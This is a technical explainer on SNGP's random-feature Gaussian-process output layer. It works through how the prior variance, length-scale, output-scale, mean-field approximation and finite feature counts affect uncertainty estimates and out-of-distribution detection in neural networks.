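Anyone implementing the method from Liu and colleagues' 2022 paper will find τ used with two meanings. They first give β the prior N(0, τI), which makes τ a variance, and the penalty in their training loss, ‖β‖²/2τ, is consistent with this. But their precision matrix begins with τI, which makes τ a precision, although they still call it the prior variance just below. The two meanings agree only at τ = 1. At τ = 0.001, the logit's variance before any data is 0.001σ² if τ is a variance and 1000σ², a million times larger, if τ is a precision.

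From here on, we set τ = 1, so the weights have prior N(0, I), the precision matrix starts at I, and σ alone sets the size of the prior variance. Starting the precision matrix at τI with output-scale σ, as some code does, gives exactly the same variance as using τ = 1 with output-scale σ/√τ.

In their 2020 experiments, Liu and colleagues set the weight penalty to zero but started the precision matrix at 0.001·I. Their variance therefore corresponds to an output-scale of about 32, while their mean corresponds to a flat prior. A strict Laplace approximation would use the same prior for both.

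### Training and prediction step by step

For two classes the whole procedure is short.

1. Draw A and b at random and freeze them.
2. Train β and the hidden layers by gradient descent, applying spectral normalization to the hidden layers after each step.
3. In the final epoch (the last pass through the training data), start from the matrix I and add p(1 − p)φφᵀ for every example.
4. Invert the resulting matrix once to get Σ.
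5. For a new input, run the network once to get h(x), and compute φ(x), then m(x) and v(x).
6. Combine m(x) and v(x) into a probability.

Strictly, the hidden layers should stay frozen during step 3, because otherwise the features of the first and last examples in the epoch come from slightly different networks. Liu and colleagues found that leaving the layers unfrozen made no significant difference, probably because the hidden representation has settled by then.

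Step 3 takes time proportional to ND² and step 4 time proportional to D³, compared with N³ for an exact Gaussian process. With 50,000 training examples and 1,024 features, the sum in step 3 takes about 5 × 10¹⁰ operations and the inversion in step 4 about 10⁹, while the exact method takes about 10¹⁴. Storage falls from 2.5 billion matrix entries to about a million. At test time, once φ(x) is available, the mean takes D multiplications and the variance about D².

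The extra computation at prediction time is modest. In 2020 Liu and colleagues measured prediction times of 6.25 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image for SNGP, 3.91 for the same network with an ordinary output layer, and 38.10 for an ensemble of ten networks.

For very large training sets, Liu and colleagues replace the sum in step 3 with a moving average. After each batch, the new precision matrix is 0.999 times the old one plus 0.001 times the batch's sum. This converges to the average sum per batch, not to the sum over the full training set, as they describe it. With 50,000 examples in batches of 250, the full sum is 200 times as large as that average. Wherever the data outweigh the prior, the moving average therefore gives a variance about 200 times too large, even after it has converged. The ranking of inputs by variance may stay roughly the same, but probabilities computed from the variance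 will be distorted. The 2022 paper uses the exact sum for CIFAR and a genomics task, and the moving average for larger tasks such as ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

### More than two classes

With K classes there are K weight vectors, and the full curvature matrix has KD rows. Its diagonal blocks, one for each class k, are

Σ_k⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ p_ik(1 − p_ik) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

where p_ik is the probability of class k for example i. Its off-diagonal blocks link the classes, because raising one class's probability lowers the others. Liu and colleagues ignore those links and treat each class separately. For 1,000 classes and 1,024 features, this cuts the storage from about 10¹² numbers to 10⁹.

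That is still a lot, so for tasks with many classes they use one matrix for all of them:

Σ⁻¹ = I + Σᵢ pᵢ*(1 − pᵢ*) φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

where pᵢ* is the largest class probability for example i. Storage falls to a million numbers, and every logit gets the same variance v(x).

This shared covariance is a lower bound on the separate ones, although Liu and colleagues call it an upper bound. If the class probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the separate weights are 0.21, 0.16 and 0.09, and the shared weight is 0.21. The shared weight is always the largest of the separate weights, because every other class has a probability of at most 1 − p*, and its weight can't exceed p*(1 − p*). Larger weights make the precision matrix larger and the variance smaller. The shortcut therefore understates the uncertainty, most of all for classes to which the network rarely assigns a high probability.

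### From mean and variance to a probability

With two classes, the probability of the first class is the average of sigmoid(f) = 1 / (1 + e^−f) over logits f drawn from a Gaussian with mean m(x) and variance v(x). This average has no closed form.

The direct approach is to draw some logits, apply the sigmoid to each and take the mean. Unlike an ensemble, this requires no further passes through the network. In 2020 Liu and colleagues drew ten samples per prediction. For a logit with mean m = 3 and variance v = 4, the exact mean probability is 0.870, and an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of about 0.06. A thousand samples reduce that to 0.006.

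The alternative is the mean-field formula:

p ≈ sigmoid( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

For m = 3 and v = 4, the formula gives 0.867. Mucsányi and colleagues derive it by replacing the sigmoid with a function that is easier to average. Let Φ(t) be the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. At zero, the sigmoid has slope 1/4 and Φ has slope 1/√(2π), so sigmoid(f) and Φ(f√(π/8)) have the same value and slope there. The average of Φ over a Gaussian has a closed form, which here is Φ(m / √(8/π + v)). Converting Φ back into a sigmoid by the same match gives the formula. This last step is optional, since computers evaluate Φ easily, but Mucsányi and colleagues report that it makes the result more accurate.

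In this formula, the variance can only pull a probability towards one half and never changes which class is more likely. If m is 0, the probability is one half whatever v is, so telling a shoe from a smudged digit still requires looking at v.

For several classes with a shared variance, the usual version divides every logit by the same factor before the softmax:

p ≈ softmax( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

The softmax version makes a further approximation by treating the other logits as if they had no variance when it computes a class's probability from how far its logit exceeds each of the others. The difference between two independent logits that each have variance v has variance 2v. For a mean difference of 3 and v = 4, the softmax version gives a probability of 0.87, while the two-class formula with the correct variance of 8 gives 0.81, so the softmax version is overconfident here. In their 2022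 experiments, Liu and colleagues still found that it performed about as well as sampling, and they used it throughout.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested such approximations more carefully. They found that the softmax version is a strong choice, but that it comes with no guarantee and can do worse than sampling. On CIFAR-10, its expected calibration error was 0.0121, compared with 0.0102 for a thousand samples, though the error bars overlap. They also tried a different closed form for the softmax, which adds v/2 to each logit. For SNGP with a shared variance, this adds the same number to every logit, so the probabilities don't change.

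They propose replacing the softmax with a sigmoid or Φ applied to each logit separately, then dividing by the total so that the results sum to 1. The Gaussian average can then be computed one logit at a time. On ImageNet, the closed form with sigmoids had a calibration error of 0.010, compared with 0.015 for a thousand samples from the same model. With Φ, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.011 and 0.012. These calibration comparisons, including the one on CIFAR-10, used a Laplace approximation on an ordinary last layer, so they are only indirect evidence about random features.

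The same paper does test SNGP with vision transformers, a newer type of image network. Replacing the softmax with Φ raised SNGP's ImageNet accuracy from 78.9% to 80.7% and lowered its average log score from 0.867 to 0.770. Much of this improvement may come from training, because Φ also allows a different loss, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. Mucsányi and colleagues found that this loss improved networks even without a Gaussian on the logits.

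Speed is a weaker reason to avoid sampling than one might expect. For a 50-layer network with 1,000 classes, drawing a thousand samples added 6% to 8% to the running time, while the mean-field formula added about 1% or less. On a smaller network with ten classes, even a single sample added 4% to 11%.

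## How the length-scale decides which inputs count as far away

The random Fourier features depend on the hidden representation h(x) only through h(x)/ℓ, so the length-scale ℓ sets the unit of distance. Doubling ℓ has the same effect on the variance as halving every distance between hidden representations. An exact Gaussian process with one training point illustrates most of the consequences.

### One training point

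Let the output-scale σ be 1 and the noise variance s² be 0.01, and let r be the distance from a new input to the only training point. The variance formula from the first section becomes

v(r) = 1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²) / 1.01

In a classifier, 400 labels with p = 0.5 at the same place would give the same curve, because each acts like a measurement with noise variance 4.

| Distance r | Share of the observed value left in the mean | Variance |
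| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| ℓ/2 | 0.87 | 0.23 |
| ℓ | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| 2ℓ | 0.13 | 0.98 |
| 3ℓ | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 10ℓ | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Nearly all of the variance's rise happens within two length-scales. Liu and colleagues describe the variance as increasing monotonically toward 1, which is true of this formula, but at 3ℓ it is already 0.9999. Moving an input a hundred times farther away can add only 0.0001, so the variance isn't useful for distinguishing far inputs from farther ones. In single-precision arithmetic, which is common in neural networks, the variance rounds to exactly 1 a little beyond four length-scales, so inputs at 5ℓ and 500ℓ have the same variance.

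The mean fades somewhat more slowly, because it depends on the kernel value while the variance depends on its square. At a distance of 2ℓ, the mean is still 13% of the observed value, and by 4ℓ it is close to zero.

More training data extends the model's reach, but a second point extends it only slightly. If the second point lies a distance ℓ behind the first, the variance at a distance ℓ in front of the first drops from 0.64 to 0.55, and at 2ℓ from 0.98 to 0.97.

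Saturation may be acceptable, because the minimax argument for distance awareness supports only a yes-or-no judgment about whether an input belongs to the training domain. A variance that is low near the data and flat everywhere else comes close to providing that judgment. The length-scale ℓ then sets how far from the data an input must be to count as outside the domain.

### Too short and too long

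Suppose that a typical held-out input from the training distribution lies 1 unit from its nearest training point, that a typical OOD input lies 4 units away, and that the observed logit at the training point is 3. The one-point formulas, combined with the mean-field formula for the probability, give these values:

| Length-scale ℓ | Variance, held-out | Variance, OOD | Probability, held-out | Probability, OOD |
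| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

At ℓ = 0.5 the held-out input is two length-scales from the data, so the model treats it as almost as far away as the OOD input. The training data also loses most of its influence on the held-out prediction, and the probability falls to 0.58. At ℓ = 40 the model treats both inputs as close to the data and gives the OOD input the same confident prediction as the held-out one. Of the four length-scales, only ℓ = 2 separates the two inputs well.

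A length-scale that is too short is much easier to notice than one that is too long. It worsens predictions on held-out data from the training distribution, so ordinary validation will usually detect it. A length-scale that is too long may cause harm only on OOD inputs, which such a validation set doesn't contain. This is a problem for any method that chooses ℓ from in-distribution data alone.

In every row of the table, the OOD input has the higher variance. A detector that only ranks inputs would therefore get a perfect AUROC at every length-scale, and one might conclude that ℓ hardly matters for detection. I don't think

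 that follows, for two reasons. With several training points the order can change: in the ring example, a length-scale of 6 made the empty centre look more familiar than the training inputs. And at ℓ = 0.5 the whole ranking rests on a variance difference of 0.02, which the error from a finite number of random features can easily swamp.

The same length-scale also applies to every class. Suppose one class forms a tight cluster, with held-out inputs 0.1 units from the training data, and another is spread out, with held-out inputs 2 units away. An OOD input 1 unit from the tight cluster is ten times as far from the training data as that cluster's held-out inputs. The one-point formula still gives it a lower variance than the spread-out class's held-out inputs, whatever ℓ is.

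### The effect of dimension

What counts as a long distance depends on how many entries h(x) has. This is easiest to work out after layer normalization, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A vector with d entries then has length √d, whatever its length was before. If two such vectors have cosine similarity c, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones, the squared distance between them is 2d(1 − c), and their correlation under the RBF kernel is

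exp(−d(1 − c) / ℓ²)

A common width for the last hidden layer of a CIFAR classifier is d = 640. At this width, unrelated representations are √1280, or about 36, apart, with little variation. If the entries are independent random numbers, about 95% of pairs are between 34.4 and 37.2 apart. With ℓ = 2, the correlation between unrelated representations is e^−160, which is effectively zero. With ℓ = √(640/2), or about 17.9, it is e^−2, or about 0.14.

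The one-point variance at these two length-scales looks very different:

| Cosine similarity to the training point | Distance | Variance at ℓ = 2 | Variance at ℓ = 17.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.999 | 1.1 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| 0.99 | 3.6 | 0.96 | 0.05 |
| 0.9 | 11.3 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 25.3 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 35.8 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

At ℓ = 2, a representation with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to a training point, only 8 degrees away, is already treated as almost completely unfamiliar. This length-scale is too short unless training packs each class into a very narrow cone and held-out inputs also fall inside those cones. The rule ℓ = √(d/2) avoids this problem. It places unrelated representations exactly two length-scales apart in any dimension, so the variance rises gradually over the whole range of similarities.

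The drawback of the longer length-scale is that small correlations matter when the training set is large. A correlation of 0.14 with a single training point has a negligible effect. But suppose that a new input and all N training points are mutually unrelated, so that every pair has correlation 0.14. Each observation then gives a little information about the overall level of the function, which all the points share. As N grows, the data determine that level, and the variance at the new input falls from 0.98 with one training point towards 1 − 0.14 = 0.86. The uncertainty is still high, but it is below the full prior variance, however little the input has in common with the training data.

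Layer normalization limits distance as well. Two normalized vectors can be at most 2√d apart, which is 50.6 for d = 640, or 2.8 length-scales at ℓ = 17.9. Normalization also discards the vector's original length. If an OOD input produces the same activations as a training input but at a tenth of the strength, the two vectors are identical after normalization, and no choice of ℓ can separate them.

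### Published length-scales

Published length-scale settings differ more than they appear to because they are given in different units, and some are ambiguous. The conversion is easy when code directly sets the spread of the random frequencies, which is 1/ℓ. A spread of 1.0 means ℓ = 1, and a spread of 0.05 means ℓ = 20.

*Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2026) reports that Rahimi and Recht fixed ℓ at 1 in their original paper on random features. The equations for SNGP's output layer also have ℓ = 1, since the kernel in both papers is exp(−‖h − h'‖²/2), but Liu and colleagues list a length-scale of 2.0 for the experiments.

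Harvey and colleagues read the 2.0 as ℓ = 2. But earlier in their 2020 paper, Liu and colleagues write the kernel as exp(−r²/2l), without squaring l. If the 2.0 refers to that l, then ℓ is √2, or about 1.41.

TensorFlow's code and documentation for this output layer imply different length-scales for the same value of the setting gp_kernel_scale. The code, *official/nlp/modeling/layers/gaussian_process.py* (2024), divides the inputs by the square root of gp_kernel_scale, so a value of 2 gives ℓ = 1.41. The documentation page, *tfm.nlp.layers.RandomFeatureGaussianProcess*, gives the kernel as exp(−r²/gp_kernel_scale), so a value of 2 gives ℓ = 1.

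If the user turns on layer normalization of the inputs and keeps the default type of random features, TensorFlow skips the division, so gp_kernel_scale has no effect and ℓ is 1 relative to the normalized vector. Liu and colleagues may well have used a different version of the code, so this may not apply to their results.

Fortuna, an open-source library for uncertainty estimation, includes the dimension-scaled rule, but the line that would apply it is commented out. According to a comment in the code, multiplying the inputs by √(2/d), which is equivalent to setting ℓ = √(d/2), "empirically leads to better performance for neural network inputs". By default, the frequency spread is 1.0, so ℓ starts at 1, but the scale is a model parameter that training can change.

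The next table converts these settings and gives the resulting correlation between unrelated, layer-normalized representations.

| Setting | ℓ | Correlation, 128 entries | Correlation, 640 entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SNGP's equations; Fortuna's default | 1 | e^−128 | e^−640 |
| SNGP's experiments, if l = 2 is not squared | 1.41 | e^−64 | e^−320 |
| SNGP's experiments, as Harvey and colleagues report them | 2 | e^−32 | e^−160 |
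| The dimension-scaled rule | 8 or 17.9 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

The column for 128 entries applies to SNGP's 2020 image experiments, in which Liu and colleagues used a random matrix to project the hidden representation down to 128 dimensions and kept layer normalization on. Unrelated representations of that width are 16 apart. For text they used no projection, and unrelated representations with BERT's 768 entries are 39 apart. Even under the reading of their setting that gives the largest length-scale, unrelated images are eight length-scales apart and unrelated sentences almost twenty.

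SNGP nevertheless classified held-out images about as accurately as an ordinary network, which would be impossible if their representations were all nearly uncorrelated with those of the training images. Training must have brought the representations of same-class inputs close together. With 128 entries and ℓ = 2, two representations have a correlation of at least one half if the angle between them is below about 12 degrees.

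### Why ℓ has no meaning alone in a trained network

Multiplying every hidden representation and ℓ by the same positive number leaves the ratio h(x)/ℓ unchanged, so the features, the mean and the variance also stay the same. A network with ℓ = 20 can therefore compute the same function as one with ℓ = 2 if its last hidden layer produces the same vectors multiplied by ten. If that layer is linear, this only requires multiplying its weights and biases by ten.

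Comparing the length-scales of two trained models is therefore not very informative without knowing how large their hidden representations are. It is more informative to divide the distance from held-out inputs to the nearest training representations by ℓ. In the one-point example, the variance is 0.23 when this ratio is 0.5 and 0.98 when it is 2, whatever the units.

Liu and colleagues found performance "not very sensitive" to the length-scale ℓ, and suggest that the hidden layers probably adjust to the kernel during training. They recommend leaving ℓ at 2.0 and tuning only the output-scale and the spectral normalization bound. Harvey and colleagues, by contrast, call random-feature models sensitive to both ℓ and σ. The two claims are compatible because Harvey and colleagues are describing a regression model that applies the features directly to fixed inputs, so no hidden layer can compensate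 for a poor length-scale.

There are several reasons why a network might not compensate fully even when it has hidden layers to train:

- The gradient that reaches the hidden layers contains a factor 1/ℓ. Two networks that start from the same weights with different length-scales therefore train differently, even though they could represent the same functions.
- A penalty on large weights makes some rescalings more costly than others.
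- Spectral normalization limits how far the hidden layers can stretch distances, which makes it harder to cancel a length-scale that is too long.
- Layer normalization just before the random features fixes the length of the vector. The network can still change the angles between representations, but it can't simply make them all larger.

The last restriction disappears if the normalization also multiplies each entry by its own learned factor, called a gain. An entry with gain g has an effective length-scale of ℓ/g. Liu and colleagues compare input layer normalization to automatic relevance determination, which gives each input dimension its own length-scale so that the model can ignore irrelevant dimensions. TensorFlow's layer uses the standard normalization with a learned gain, while Fortuna by default uses a version without one. The nominal ℓ is therefore only a starting point in TensorFlow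 but constrains the model more firmly in Fortuna, at least if the user also keeps Fortuna's kernel scale fixed.

If the hidden layers come from an earlier training run and stay frozen, this adaptation cannot happen. The distances between representations are then fixed, so ℓ matters as much as it does for a Gaussian process on raw inputs, and a default of 1 or 2 could be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

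Even full adaptation wouldn't guarantee good OOD detection. Minimizing the training loss favors representations that help predict the training labels. The loss contains no term for inputs outside the training domain, so it doesn't train the network to place them more than two length-scales from the data. Accuracy could be the same at ℓ = 1 and ℓ = 20 while the AUROC differed considerably.

Testing this would require training the same network at several length-scales and measuring the AUROC on near and far OOD inputs for each. The 2020 paper by Liu and colleagues gives OOD results only for the recommended setting. Their later remark about insensitivity refers to "performance" in general and may not cover OOD detection, so it is weak evidence that the default ℓ is safe for that purpose.

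## How the output-scale limits the uncertainty reported far away

The length-scale sets how far an input must be from the training data before its logit variance levels off, and the output-scale σ sets the value at which it levels off. In the exact Gaussian process formula, the logit variance v(x) is σ² minus a term that is never negative, so it cannot exceed σ² for any input, however far that input is from the training data.

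The random-feature classifier has almost the same limit. Its precision matrix starts at I, and training examples only add to it, so they can only lower the variance from its starting value, φ(x)·φ(x). That starting value is close to σ² when there are many features.

### What the ceiling does to confidence

The mean-field formula divides the mean logit by √(1 + πv/8) before applying the sigmoid. For a two-class problem with a mean logit of 4, it gives these confidences:

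| Variance v | Divisor | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 2.22 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 6.35 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 19.8 | 0.55 |

The divisor grows only with the square root of the variance, so lowering the confidence to 0.51 would take a variance of about 25,000, or an output-scale of about 160. With an output-scale of σ = 1, the largest possible variance lowers the confidence by less than 0.02.

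A prediction therefore becomes fully uniform only if the mean logit also falls to zero. Under an RBF kernel it does, and at ordinary output-scales this accounts for most of the move toward a uniform prediction. Suppose the mean logit is 4 at a single training location and fades with the kernel. Two length-scales away, the mean is 0.54, which gives a probability of 0.63 with no variance, 0.61 with σ = 1 and 0.52 with σ = 10. Three length-scales away, the mean is 0.04, and the probability is 0.51 even with no variance.

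Liu and colleagues prove that SNGP's prediction becomes uniform far from the data. In their proof, the mean logit goes to zero and the variance goes to a constant, which has no effect in the mean-field formula when the mean is zero. The proof relies on kernel values that vanish with distance. With finitely many random features, the mean logit can remain nonzero far away, and then the size of σ matters.

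Even where the mean is zero, σ affects how strongly the model's output indicates a lack of data. With σ = 0.1, logits drawn from the model's distribution give probabilities within a few hundredths of one half. With σ = 10, about 83% of draws give one of the classes a probability above 0.9. The average probability is one half in both cases, but only the larger σ makes the draws disagree strongly enough to distinguish a shoe from a smudged digit.

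### Very confident fits

The variance far away is only useful in comparison with the variance at the training data, which depends on the p(1 − p) weights. Suppose n training examples share one hidden representation and the model gives each of them probability p for the first class. The precision matrix is then

Σ⁻¹ = I + n p(1 − p) φφᵀ

Multiplying φ by this matrix stretches it by a factor of 1 + σ²n p(1 − p), because φ·φ = σ². The variance at that location is therefore

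v = σ² / (1 + σ²n p(1 − p))

With σ = 1 and n = 100, the variance at the training data rises from 0.50 at p = 0.99 to 0.91 at p = 0.999. The maximum is 1, so a very confident fit can make the training data look nearly as uncertain as regions with no data.

A larger output-scale restores the contrast. The next table keeps n = 100 and p = 0.999 (a mean logit of 6.9).

| Output-scale σ | Variance at the data | Variance far away | Confidence at the data |
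| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.00999 | 0.01 | 0.999 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.997 |
| 10 | 9.1 | 100 | 0.962 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10,000 | 0.957 |

As σ grows, the variance at the data levels off at 1/(n p(1 − p)), here about 10, while the variance far away keeps growing. A larger σ also makes the classifier somewhat less confident at the data. The variance far away becomes much larger than the variance at the data once σ² is well above 1/(n p(1 − p)).

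The extreme rows also depend on a mismatch between the fit and the covariance. If training minimizes the loss with the penalty ½‖β‖², and all n labels are the first class, the best weights satisfy β̂ = n(1 − p)φ. The mean logit is then m = σ²n(1 − p), and substituting this into the variance formula gives

v = σ² / (1 + p·m)

With σ = 1, reaching p = 0.999 would take about 6,900 identical examples, not 100, and the variance would then be about an eighth of the ceiling. So the variance at the training data can be nearly as high as it is far away only if the penalty used in training is much weaker than the prior used for the covariance, or if training does not reach the optimum.

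The 2020 version of SNGP had no weight penalty, but its covariance corresponds to σ² = 1,000. With 100 examples and p = 0.999, the variance at the data is 9.9, or 1% of the ceiling. If SNGP had dropped the penalty but started the matrix at I, the variance at the data would have been much closer to the ceiling.

### One scale written as two

The model does not need both the output-scale σ and the prior variance τ of the output weights, because the prior over functions depends on them only through σ²τ. For example, σ = 2 with τ = 1 gives the same prior as σ = 1 with τ = 4.

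The fitted mean is the same too. Doubling the features and halving the weights leaves the logits unchanged, and the penalty ‖β‖²/2τ also stays the same if τ is divided by four. A grid search over both the feature scale and τ therefore trains the same model several times. Harvey and colleagues avoid this by fixing the penalty at ½‖v‖², where v is their symbol for the weights, and leaving σ free.

The equivalence holds for the best weights but not at every step of training. Under plain gradient descent, one step on the output weights changes the logits by an amount proportional to σ², so at the same learning rate the logits initially change 400 times as fast with σ = 20 as with σ = 1. If training stops early, or there is no penalty, two settings with the same σ²τ can give different classifiers.

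### σ as a temperature

Liu and colleagues compare σ to the temperature in temperature scaling, because a larger σ increases the variance and so shrinks the logits in the mean-field formula. They report that calibration is sensitive to σ. The comparison is useful but inexact, because ordinary temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, whereas SNGP's divisor varies by input between 1 and roughly √(1 + πσ²/8) and is largest far from the data.

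They recommend choosing σ by minimizing a proper scoring rule on a small held-out set from the training distribution, and they use the log score in their experiments. The data is held out because large networks overfit their training examples, which makes variance estimates from those examples unreliable.

The chosen values differ greatly. The table below shows what some of them imply if the precision matrix starts at I. AugMix is a data augmentation method that trains the model on randomly altered copies of the images, and the genomics task is to identify bacteria from DNA sequences.

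| Task | Tuned σ | Largest divisor | Confidence at the ceiling for a mean logit of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 12.6 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 with AugMix | 1 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| Genomics | 0.001 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

Taken at face value, the genomics setting limits the variance to about a millionth. A variance that small has practically no effect on the predicted probabilities, so any benefit there has to come from the mean.

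The CIFAR-100 rows suggest that tuning σ on held-out data has the same problem as tuning the length-scale that way. The held-out score mostly favors the σ that corrects confidence near the training set. A network that needs less correction there, possibly because of AugMix, gets a small σ, which also lowers the most uncertainty it can report on any input. If a far input keeps a mean logit of 4, its confidence is 0.97 with AugMix's σ and 0.70 with the other σ.

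For ImageNet, Liu and colleagues list σ = 1, but this value isn't comparable with the others. The moving average they use there starts from 0.001·I, so the variance ceiling starts at 1,000. Each batch then multiplies that starting matrix by 0.999, leaving less than 1% of it after 5,000 batches. In feature directions absent from the training data, the variance can then be more than 100 times the initial ceiling.

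### Whether σ changes the ranking of inputs

Liu and colleagues also report that σ generally has little effect on OOD detection. They suggest this is probably because multiplying all the uncertainties by a constant leaves their order unchanged. But changing σ inside the model does not multiply all the variances by the same constant. Near plentiful data the variance approaches a level that does not depend on σ, while far away it is proportional to σ².

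A small example shows that the order can change. It has 100 training examples with p = 0.99 at one location and 100 with p = 0.5 at another, so far apart that they are uncorrelated. The comparison is between a test input at the confident location and an OOD input one length-scale from the ambiguous location, with the training probabilities kept fixed.

| Output-scale σ | Variance, test input | Variance, OOD input |
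| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.0099 | 0.0093 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 63 |

Below σ ≈ 0.72, the OOD input has the lower variance. The 100 ambiguous examples carry 25 times as much weight as the 100 confident ones, and when σ is small, this outweighs the difference in distance. When σ is large, both groups determine the logit well at their own locations, so the order depends on distance. This is some reason to choose a large σ when using variance as the score, although the order stops changing once σ is large enough.

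The claim is weaker still for scores based on the largest class probability, which depend on the mean as well as the variance. σ controls how much the variance counts. Suppose a test input has a mean logit of 3 and a variance of 5% of the ceiling, while an OOD input has a mean logit of 4 and a variance at the ceiling. With σ = 1, their confidences are 0.95 and 0.97, so the OOD input is scored as more familiar. With σ = 10, they are 0.85 and 0.65, and the order switches at σ ≈ 1.5. As σ approaches zero, the score approaches the ordinary softmax confidence, which is not distance-aware by itself.

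With three or more classes, even an ordinary temperature can change how inputs rank by their largest probability. Logits of (4, 0, 0) give a largest probability of 0.96, and logits of (10, 7, 0) give 0.95. At a temperature of 2, which divides the logits by 2, these probabilities become 0.79 and 0.81.

This matters for Liu and colleagues' claim because their main OOD results use the largest softmax probability, not the variance, and their explanation about constant scaling does not cover that score. Their observation may still be right for their benchmarks, for instance if most of the OOD images already had small mean logits. More recent measurements by Mucsányi and colleagues suggest that the choice of score makes little difference for mild shifts. When they used a Laplace approximation on an ordinary last layer to distinguish ImageNet photographs from slightly corrupted ones, the AUROC was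 0.639 for mutual information, which estimates epistemic uncertainty, and 0.635 for the entropy of the averaged prediction.

### ReLU features have no ceiling

A Bayesian last layer can have unbounded variance. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) puts a Gaussian distribution over the last-layer weights of an ordinary two-class ReLU network. The variance then grows without limit along a ray αx, but the confidence still doesn't fall to one half.

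The reason is that the mean grows too. Far enough along the ray, each feature is a linear function of α, as in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Let u be the vector of their growth rates, and let μ and Σ be the mean and covariance of the weights. The mean logit then grows like α μ·u and the variance like α² uᵀΣu. The divisor in the mean-field formula is the square root of something quadratic, so it also grows linearly. The factors of α cancel, and the logit after division settles at

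μ·u / √((π/8) uᵀΣu)

The example network from the first section, with hidden units max(0, x) and max(0, x − 2) and output weights 2 and −1.5, shows the effect. These weights are now independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the constant stays fixed. The last column adds a variance of 0.01x³, for reasons explained below.

| Input x | Fixed weights | Uncertain weights | Uncertain weights plus cubic variance |
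| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.911 | 0.903 |
| 10 | 0.9991 | 0.845 | 0.822 |
| 20 | 0.999994 | 0.804 | 0.765 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.766 | 0.664 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.757 | 0.562 |

With uncertain weights, the confidence levels off at 0.756. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that the limit is at most sigmoid(‖μ‖ / √(πλ/8)), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. The bound is below 1 whenever λ is positive, but it can be very loose, as in this example, where it is 0.9997.

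Kristiadi and colleagues also show that increasing the prior variance of the weights lowers the confidence far from the data, but only to a limit. The same weights determine the logits near the data and far from it, so training examples that constrain the weights restrict the variance everywhere. In an RBF model, by contrast, the data have almost no influence many length-scales away, and the variance there rises with σ² without limit. In both designs, a very large prior variance also makes the model underconfident on familiar inputs, as Kristiadi and colleagues point out for theirs.

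In 2021, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, removed the remaining confidence by making the variance grow faster than the square of the distance. They imagine infinitely many extra ReLU features max(0, x − c), with their kinks c spread evenly from zero outwards. At x, only the features with c below x are active, and each contributes a variance proportional to (x − c)². Adding them up gives

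∫₀ˣ (x − c)² dc = x³/3

A finite set of features has no new kinks beyond some distance, so its variance grows quadratically. In the infinite set, the number of active features keeps growing with x, so the variance grows cubically. The extra features have mean zero, so the mean logit still grows like α while the divisor grows like α^1.5. The logit after division therefore shrinks like 1/√α, and with K classes every probability tends to 1/K. The 0.01x³ in the table is a scaled-down version of the cubic variance term.

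| Model | Mean logit | Variance | Confidence far away |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU network, fixed weights | grows like α | 0 | tends to 1 |
| ReLU network, uncertain weights | grows like α | grows like α² | levels off below 1 |
| With infinitely many extra ReLU features | grows like α | grows like α³ | tends to 1/K |
| Exact RBF Gaussian process | tends to 0 | tends to σ² | tends to 1/K |

The RBF row holds if the distance between hidden representations grows with α. Confidence also falls much faster in the RBF model than in the infinite-feature model. The RBF mean is negligible after a few length-scales, whereas the infinite-feature model's cubic variance still leaves a confidence of 0.56 at x = 1,000 in the example above.

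The extension needs no retraining. After centring and scaling, the data lie near zero, where the cubic term is tiny, so Kristiadi and colleagues add its variance to that of a trained network. They tested it by multiplying test images by factors of up to 100. Confidence stayed above the uniform level without the extension on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, most clearly on the digits, but fell to uniform at fairly small factors when the extension was added.

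For more realistic inputs, Kristiadi and colleagues also applied the cubic term to the hidden representations. Choosing the term's scale by the likelihood of validation data tended to leave the model overconfident outside the training data, the same weakness as tuning σ on held-out data. With this choice, the false positive rate of OOD detection, at a true positive rate of 95%, fell from 24.8% to 3.9% for networks trained on handwritten digits but only from 29.8% to 29.6% for CIFAR-10. Adding synthetic noise images to the tuning data lowered the CIFAR-10 rate to 24.2% but slightly worsened calibration on familiar images. Kristiadi and colleagues attribute this trade-off to OOD inputs close to the training data, because a single scale cannot give high variance to those inputs and low variance to the training data.

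## What a finite number of random features does to uncertainty far from the data

Unlike an exact RBF kernel, a finite sum of cosines does not decay to zero with distance. The four frequencies in the earlier hand-checked example, 0.3, 0.7, 1.1 and 1.6, are all multiples of 0.1, so every cosine completes a whole number of cycles over a distance of 20π, or about 62.8 length-scales. An input that far from 0 has the same features as the input at 0, so the model gives both the same prediction and the same uncertainty.

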